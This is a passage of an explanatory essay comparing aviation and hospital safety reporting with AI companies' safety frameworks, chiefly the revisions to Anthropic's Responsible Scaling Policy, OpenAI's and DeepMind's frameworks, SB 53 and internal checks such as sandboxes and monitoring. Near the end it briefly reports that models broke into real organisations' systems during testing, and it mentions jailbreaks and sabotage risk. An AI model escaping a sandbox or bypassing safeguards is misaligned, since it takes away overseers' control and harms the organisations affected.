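At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, looked for the same omission elsewhere. Its report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as complete only if the crew had moved every required surface all the way in both directions, with an allowance for sensor error.

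| Check before take-off | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 118,375 | 82.3% |
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.6% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.0% |

The Bedford pilots were therefore far from typical, though more than one flight in six took off without a complete check. The true rate was probably higher, because the figure comes from operators with a flight-data programme. Only about 1% of business operators had one at the time, and those that choose to monitor themselves are likely to be more careful than the rest.

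News of the crash had little lasting effect on average, even though pilots already knew the rule and had now learnt that breaking it had killed seven people. The share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.8% before the accident to 1.5% after it, but by the end of 2015 it was back at the three-year average of 2.0%. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.7% up to the NTSB's final report and 17.6% in the three months after it.

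### Flight data and observed flights

Airlines have routinely looked for this kind of habit since the 1990s. In *flight-data monitoring*, an airline copies the recordings from its ordinary flights and uses software to find events that exceed a set limit, such as an overly fast descent. Analysts look for patterns across the fleet, usually without seeing the pilots' names. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) notes that this monitoring can cover every flight by a properly equipped aircraft, unlike observers or voluntary reports.

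Recordings do not show what the pilots intended. The magazine Flying pointed out that the business-jet study could not establish why crews skipped the check, largely because the data were anonymous. Operators would not have shared them otherwise. The software also finds only what someone has thought to search for. Events that cross a limit do not necessarily lead towards a crash, and the National Research Council found that nobody had shown that any such indicator predicts fatal accidents.

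Observers in the cockpit can see some of what the recorder misses, such as a pilot who answers a checklist item without looking. In a *line operations safety audit*, trained observers ride on ordinary flights and take notes that the airline agrees not to use against the crew. Berman's study of 60 flights used much the same method. The NTSB cites audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49% of which involved at least one intentional departure from procedure. The real figure may be higher, since the crews knew someone was watching.

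### Separating the reporter from the regulator

The person who took a shortcut often knows why, but has good reason to keep quiet. Before the mid-1970s, American pilots also had no way to warn crews at other airlines. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* (2026) reports that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but their airline had warned only its own pilots.

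The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but it also had the power to fine pilots and suspend their licences, so they had little reason to trust it. It therefore asked NASA, which has no such power, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened. A detachable strip carries the sender's name.
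2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, they pass it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Otherwise they may contact the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and send it back, keeping no copy.
4. They remove anything else that could identify the people involved, add the most useful reports to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards.

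The returned strip proves that the sender filed a report, and the FAA does not see what the report contained. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record a finding against the pilot. It will not impose a fine or suspension, however, if the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he should have become aware of it.

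Because of the first condition, the waiver rewards people more for reporting lapses than for reporting drift. A pilot who forgets the control check can earn the waiver, but one who habitually skips it cannot, because skipping it is deliberate. The FAA still may not use his report against him, but the report doesn't protect him if an inspector finds out about the habit some other way.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports through the system in 50 years and has issued more than 8,150 alerts. It now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. NASA accepts that the number of accidents the system has prevented cannot be known.

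### What voluntary reports cannot show

The number of reports depends on two things:

reports received = events that happened × share of them that people report.

The FAA advises against using the reports crews send to NASA to measure trends or how common a problem is, because the number of reports depends on how often crews report a problem as well as how often it happens. If 1,000 crews forget a step and 10% report it, NASA receives 100 reports. If it receives 80 the next year, crews may have forgotten the step 800 times, or they may have forgotten it 1,000 times again and reported 8% of the cases. NASA also does not verify the reports.

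The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a similar programme for charter and business operators, has had trouble interpreting declines in reports. According to the aviation news service AIN (2025), the foundation said in August 2025 that reported violations might have fallen because operations had become safer or simply because employees were reporting less. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* nevertheless calls the year's fall in reports an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, while promising to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) is more careful, and concludes that the reports can be used to direct attention to risks but not yet to measure how much risk has changed.

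The mix of reported events is also skewed, because pilots often file to obtain the waiver, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, examines 200 reports from the 1990s in which crews had failed to keep track of their aircraft. More than half of the consequences it lists were departures from the assigned altitude. Controllers can see those departures on their screens, so altitude errors may not make up half of all such failures.

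The accounts are still useful for finding causes. In 40% of the reports, the crew mentioned at most one other task, although the researchers had expected these failures to occur when crews were overloaded. Pilots also described programming the flight computer or reading charts during a climb or descent, when they could have done these jobs in level flight. An airline can address this without knowing how often it happens.

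### Just culture

A promise never to punish anyone would produce more reports, but it would also protect a pilot who flew drunk. *Just culture* is the usual compromise. James Reason popularised the idea in 1997, and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wrote a primer on it for health care executives in 2001. Marx's later work sorts conduct into three kinds, which the examples here apply to the control check.

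| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A radio call interrupts the pilot, who forgets the check | Support the pilot and make the step harder to forget |
| Risky habit | The pilot skips the check because the controls have always been free | Coach the pilot and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | A colleague warns that the lock may be on, and the pilot takes off without looking | Discipline |

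To tell them apart, a manager asks first whether the person meant to depart from the procedure. If not, it was an error. If so, the manager asks whether the person knew that the risk was serious and unjustified, and went ahead anyway. Someone who did was reckless, while someone who had stopped seeing the danger had a risky habit. The result should not affect the answer, so a pilot who skips the check and lands safely deserves the same response as one who crashes. (The FAA's waiver fails this standard, since it does not cover accidents.)

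Reason also recommended a *substitution test*, which he took from the psychologist Neil Johnston. The manager asks whether other people with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming one person is unfair and unlikely to help. The Bedford pilots would fail this test, because crews on most business flights completed the check. An airline captain who lands from an unstable approach would pass, because about 97% of crews in that position also land.

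The second result shows a weakness in the test, because everyone passes it once a whole profession has drifted. That is a good reason not to single out one captain, but it does not make the practice safe. Managers who use the test need to treat a pass as evidence of a problem with the rule, the training or their own enforcement, and correct it.

### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, has argued since the 2000s that the categories matter less than who gets to apply them. An act becomes "reckless" only when someone calls it that, usually a manager or prosecutor who knows how badly things turned out. Such people judge those below them far more often than themselves. They apply the test to a nurse's shortcut, but usually not to the decision to leave her ward short of staff. Allinson similarly complained that explaining Challenger by routine and culture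 can place too little blame on the people at the top.

The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, illustrates the problem. In December 2017 she overrode a safeguard on an electronic drug cabinet and gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died. Vaught had admitted the error at once. She said that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinet every day. If that was true, the override was a risky habit and giving the wrong drug was an honest error. Prosecutors pointed to the warnings she had missed and charged her with reckless homicide. In 2022 a jury convicted her of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide. The hospital faced no criminal charge, although it had broken the law by not reporting the error to the state.

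Defenders of just culture reply that someone has to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Without one, patients and passengers would see institutions protecting their staff, and managers would go on punishing people with no test to restrain them. The better remedy is to share the power to decide. In the reporting programmes that American airlines run for their staff, a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides by consensus how to handle a report. An organisation can also have the panel judge the conduct before learning the outcome, and apply the same questions to managers' decisions.

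This is a good answer for a pilot with a strong union but a poor one for Vaught, because no agreement between a hospital and its staff can bind a prosecutor. Dekker would go further and ask who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it, instead of which rule someone broke. That may suit errors and habits better than punishment does, but someone must still decide what to do about the rare person who is dangerous.

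### Why medicine got less from reporting

Hospitals adopted incident reporting in the late 1990s and 2000s, often citing aviation as the model. England's national system, which opened in 2003, was receiving about two million reports a year by the late 2010s, many times as many as NASA. Yet hospital reporting systems miss most of the harm. David Classen and colleagues (2011) had reviewers search 795 patient records at three American hospitals for signs of harm, such as an order for an antidote. They found 354 cases, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' systems captured 14% of the harm suffered by older patients on Medicare.

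One reason is that hospitals copied aviation's reporting system without separating the body that receives reports from the one that can punish. Staff usually report to the hospital that employs them, which can also discipline them. AI companies' internal reporting channels have the same weakness. A 2005 American law keeps many safety reports out of court, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver of penalties. Doctors, who have the most to lose from a lawsuit, rarely file reports. In a study of more than 92,000 reports from 26 American hospitals, doctors had filed fewer than 2%.

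Hospitals also receive more reports than they can use. NASA employs experienced pilots and controllers to read the reports it receives. In England's system, clinicians reviewed mainly the reports of death and severe harm. The system used much of the rest for statistics, the purpose for which voluntary reports are least suited. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both industries, argued in 2016 that health care had focused on collecting many reports and neglected investigating them. Staff have little reason to file another report if they never hear what happened to the last one.

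Besides fear and poor feedback, harm goes unreported because staff often don't see it as something to report. The inspector general found that this was true of about three-fifths of the harmful events. Some were known side effects, or complications so common that nobody thought of them as incidents. Immunity would not get these events reported, because people have to see an event as abnormal before they consider whether it is safe to mention. Hospitals have no equivalent of the flight recorder, but they could review a random sample of patient records every month, as Classen's team did, and ask staff about the harm that nobody had reported.

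## AI companies' safety frameworks as commitments to themselves

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers followed their procedures while their standards slipped. AI companies face a similar danger with their *frontier safety frameworks*, which are published policies on dangerous capabilities, because they write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its framework's central promise, which was to stop training or deploying models if its safeguards fell behind. Defenders and critics disagree about whether the company had learnt something or given in to pressure.

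### Threshold, safeguard and consequence

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called the promises in these frameworks *if-then commitments*. A company that fears its models will one day help people make biological weapons first sets a *capability threshold*, such as a model being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make such a weapon. It then lists the safeguards it must have by the time a model reaches the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model. Finally, it says what it will do if the model is ready before the safeguards are.

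Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Its section "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" set out what Anthropic would do if the required safeguards were missing. The company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the model. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until security was good enough.

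Anthropic would have had to impose these penalties on itself, so in practice the commitment was soft, although the penalties sound hard. Its strength depended on how much breaking it would damage the company's standing with its staff, customers and regulators. As in the earlier example of present bias, a pause is easy to promise two years ahead but harder to carry out once the company has a finished model, waiting customers and rivals about to release their own models.

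Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. No instrument measures how much a model would help a weapon-maker, in the way that a dial shows a pilot the aircraft's speed. Announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

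### The policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic borrowed the structure of its first policy from the safety levels of biology laboratories. Each higher AI Safety Level (ASL) required stricter safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to complete them once it understood what such models could do.

The early versions had escape clauses. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In version 2.0, published in October 2024, it allowed itself a wider exception that ordinary competition could trigger. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American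 government to regulate.

With version 2.0, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of the letter of the first version in four ways, which it lists on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026).

| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy, without amending the policy | It reworded the policy to remove the ambiguity |
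| Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance | It began to track such gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to show the required safety margin | It replaced the margin with a more general requirement |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques look more serious than the late tests. One of them, best-of-N, lets a model try a problem several times and keeps the best answer. A model that solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Testers who allow only one attempt may conclude that a model is far from a threshold when it is close.

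In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule. That can be the right response when the rule is at fault, and Anthropic said the three-month deadline had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered, but that difficulty also means outsiders cannot know whether the list is complete.

Two later changes attracted less attention. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds did not fall naturally into levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

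Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. It argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to obtain a stolen one, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic acted on it just before the standard first applied.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the revision to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

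Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. What remains of the promise to delay is in an appendix and applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

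| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell |
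| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and is not in the appendix. It covers the situation in which a company would be most tempted to cut corners, which may also be the most common. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also expects that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in.

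The rewrite therefore reversed the default. Version 2 required Anthropic to have the safeguards unless a reckless rival gave it a reason to lower them, whereas version 3 requires it to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or behaving well. Like any company, Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so. It added a sentence confirming this freedom in April 2026, after readers found the text unclear.

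Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. The argument has some force, but every developer can use it. If five companies each create a fifth of the risk, each can say that its own pause would remove only a fifth, and all five continue. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report justifying a decision to go ahead if that decision depends heavily on a comparison with rivals' risks. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust appoints some of the company's directors.

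Under version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the trust can now require an outside review of any of Anthropic's *Risk Reports*, which describe the dangers of its models and appear every three to six months. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These are real powers over information, but the trust cannot veto changes to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to publish it earlier.

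### A threshold that kept moving

After the rewrite, the commitments to delay take effect when a model meets the definition of "highly capable". An outside review also becomes compulsory at that point if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of a Risk Report. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the definition, and it changed the definition's wording twice in under five months.

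Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company explained that it meant progress in the abilities of AI systems, and that this progress need not double in speed when researchers become twice as productive. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' gain in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

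In July Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other causes, such as a chip shortage, slow it by as much, so overall progress looks steady. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may continue. This reading is defensible, but it means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

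According to WPXI, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI itself was much of the reason. This does not establish that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold, which depends on how progress in overall capabilities compares with the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and on whether the trend seems likely to accelerate further. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the choice of measure and baseline could determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

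### Public goals in place of fixed requirements

Much of what Anthropic used to require of itself is now in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot meet it. The early results are good. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, meeting this goal almost three months before the target date of 1 January 2027. The system's findings had to be at least as substantial as those of all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses.

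Anthropic chose the goals, set the dates and graded the results, so one should expect a high success rate, as with the data-entry workers who chose their own cautious targets. A goal can still be useful if it makes staff do work they would otherwise put off. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal with a deadline, a set of policy proposals on how fast AI development should go.

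### The argument over the pause

Karnofsky defended the rewrite on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate. He thought the old policy had done some good, because the need to meet ASL-3 had driven work on making models robust to *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. But he thought the later requirements had done harm. Nobody knew how to meet them, so finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have meant stopping, possibly for a long time. This put pressure on the staff who assessed the models to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed.

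An assessment that Anthropic published on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, fits this account. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. Crossing that threshold did not require a pause, so the company could be cautious without having to stop. A threshold that did require a pause would have been a much harder test for its assessors.

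Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and other critics on the site replied that a promise is not binding if its maker can rewrite it, and that people had relied on this one. A researcher might have taken a job at Anthropic because of the pledge, or a legislator might have thought regulation less urgent. Neither could easily undo the decision when the company changed its policy.

The pledge could not force Anthropic to do anything, as critics say, but it may still have had an effect. Most savers stay in Save More Tomorrow although nothing binds them. Meeting the ASL-3 standard took money and effort, and Anthropic did it, though it might have done so anyway, since some other companies built similar filters. But a saver who stays enrolled gives up little on any one day, whereas a company that stops training could lose its place in the industry. A soft commitment is likely to hold only when the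 temptation to break it is small.

Karnofsky's point about pressure on assessors is strong, but it supports a different remedy at least as well. If staff who would suffer from a pause cannot judge fairly whether the threshold has been reached, the company could keep its commitment to pause and let someone who would not suffer decide. Airlines dealing with unstable approaches can similarly either relax the limits or rely less on the captain's judgement. Transferring the decision would not have solved Anthropic's other problem, that nobody may be able to build the strongest safeguards yet. Critics can reply that this is exactly the situation in which the company had promised to stop.

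The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, gave the rewrite a mixed verdict, and there is a good case for that view. Anthropic now discloses more about its models' risks and has stopped making a promise it did not expect to keep. But disclosing a risk reduces it only if somebody acts on the disclosure, and Anthropic weakened its commitment to act.

### How to tell a lapse from a change of mind

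A company may revise its safety framework because it gave in to pressure or because it changed its mind, and the new text can be the same in either case. A company that gives in to pressure will usually have reasons for the revision, and its managers may believe them. Since outsiders cannot see what the managers believe, they can instead look at how the company made the change.

| What to look at | Suggests a change of mind | Suggests a lapse |
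|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company publishes the change well before it takes effect | The change appears on the day, or after the company has broken the rule |
| Timing | The rule is not about to apply | The rule is about to stop something the company wants to do |
| Approval | Someone who gains nothing from the change agrees to it | Only the people whom the rule restrains approve it |
| Replacement | Another safeguard covers the same danger | Nothing does, or only a vaguer promise |
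| Reason | It would hold without the current deadline | It applies only to the case at hand |

None of these signs is decisive. Timing is especially hard to interpret, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. A company that knew the tests could also prepare a change months ahead to pass them. That would still be an improvement, since early notice gives staff and the public time to object.

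By Anthropic's own account, its shortfalls in 2024 were lapses. Anthropic later lengthened the interval between tests and gave a reason unrelated to any particular model, so this looks like a genuine change of mind prompted by a lapse. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the timing and notice were poor, and it did not replace what it removed. But it gave a general reason for the change, and the evidence does not settle whether this was also a genuine change of mind.

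The end of the pause pledge is the most important case, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which gave people who had relied on the pledge no time to respond. It made the change before the highest safeguards were required, but when it could already foresee needing them. The new version covers the same dangers with more disclosure and a much narrower duty to delay. The reason for the change was general, but not new. In 2024 Anthropic had foreseen that a less careful rival might make its own restraint pointless, and had written an exception for that case while keeping the pledge as its default.

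The most likely reading is that Anthropic still endorses the safeguards but no longer endorses the commitment device of binding itself to them unilaterally. The company's later conduct fits this reading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He also announced a delay to the training of its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

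A waiting period is easier to verify than the old pledge because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days. The gap between 14 days and 60 shows roughly how much of his own recommendation Amodei thinks the company can realistically follow before its rivals have to.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

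Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and calls the framework's thresholds "critical capability levels". A governance body within the company must agree that the safeguards are adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

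| Company | How rivals' conduct can affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The duty to delay applies only if rivals are far behind or have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | It may adjust requirements after a rival's unsafe release, on stated conditions and in public |
| Google DeepMind | It may make adoption depend on what others do |

OpenAI has the best escape clause of the three, because outsiders can check whether it has announced an adjustment. Google DeepMind's is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as abusing it. Together, the clauses create a risk of successive reductions in safeguards. If one developer lowers its safeguards, a second may cite the first and a third may cite the second, although neither would have done so without an example. Anthropic's policy also has a clause that could strengthen its safeguards. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard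 that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

OpenAI's thresholds began to matter in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, describes early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds mostly dating from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

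A company that rewrites a rule just as it starts to apply does poorly on the test of timing. But OpenAI applied the existing version without waiting for the new one. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and accepted that this required stronger safeguards. Applying an inconvenient rule while revising it is good evidence that a company still endorses it. A fuller judgement depends on whether the new framework is stricter or more lenient for a model like Astra.

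By November OpenAI was asking for standards that would apply to everyone. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the proposal is that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic expects the same difficulty with its promises to delay.

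OpenAI also proposes to base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Because perplexity is a number, this would remove some of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. But it measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ in how much they would help someone make a weapon or how easy they are to monitor, so OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

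### How companies have kept voluntary promises

From July 2023, 16 leading AI companies also made joint voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on public evidence of what it had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

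The scores measure what companies disclosed, and some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But if nobody can check a company's promise, it does little to reassure the people it was made to.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. That promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which commits it to delay only when its rivals are far behind or acting responsibly. But the Seoul text lets companies choose their own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it has changed its thresholds rather than broken its promise.

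Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the AI Seoul Summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. The study rated the quality of the documents, not whether companies followed them, but it shows that a company can keep its promise to publish a framework while committing to little in it.

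In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed another set of voluntary standards, described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The White House commitments of 2023 give reason to expect uneven compliance unless someone publishes how each company performs.

### What California's law adds

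The California law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

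This is closer to a hard commitment, because the company no longer decides whether to punish itself. But the maximum penalty is tiny compared with what a large developer could gain from an early release. WPXI reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, about 80,000 times the maximum penalty. A company might pay the fine and carry on, as in the earlier worked example. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit might deter it more than the fine.

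The law largely lets the company decide what its framework contains. The company must explain how it sets thresholds and chooses safeguards, but the law does not say how strict either should be. The company's lawyers now have a reason to remove ambitious promises, because a company that promises little is less likely to violate its framework.

Anthropic's solution was to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to meet SB 53. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real". The separation may have allowed Anthropic to keep recommendations in the voluntary policy that lawyers would not let it make enforceable. But it also means that breaking the voluntary policy would probably not by itself violate SB 53, though lying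 about it might, because the law bans misleading statements.

SB 53 does little to separate lapses from changes of mind. A company may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, requiring the company to publish by the day a change takes effect. Legislators could let companies tighten a framework at once but make them wait, say, 90 days before loosening it. A company that had changed its mind would lose little by waiting, but one that wanted to release a particular model next week would have to meet the old standard first.

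## Internal checks at AI companies, on staff and on models

A safety framework has an effect only if someone inside the company tests each model and has the power to stop work on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff, committees and monitoring software for this. In 2026, models from both companies nevertheless broke into real organisations' systems during testing, before most of the checks on a release had begun.

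### Who can stop a model

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in *sandboxes*, computing environments meant to be sealed off from other systems. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. In the first stage, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's *alignment*, its tendency to behave as its developers intend.

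The table shows the main checks at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Testing staff | Nothing directly, but a high result calls for stronger safeguards |
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Leaders from several departments | Nothing directly, since it only makes recommendations |
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | One named executive, with the chief executive | Training or release |
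| Board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Directors | A release |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Directors and trustees | A decision to go ahead that depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Multi-party authorisation | A second employee | One person's access to a model's weights |
| System card | Staff who write up the tests | Nothing, but it makes the results public |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets senior managers approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations. The board committee oversees their decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead without the required safeguards. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over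 as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

At both companies, the people who normally make the decisions are also responsible for the company's progress. Directors can overrule them, but rely largely on information from managers.

Multi-party authorisation guards against a different danger, an employee who steals or tampers with a model. Under plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. For temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. A thief would need to deceive or recruit someone else. The colleague who approves access could become careless, as nurses do with routine double checks, and the arrangement does not protect against bad decisions by management.

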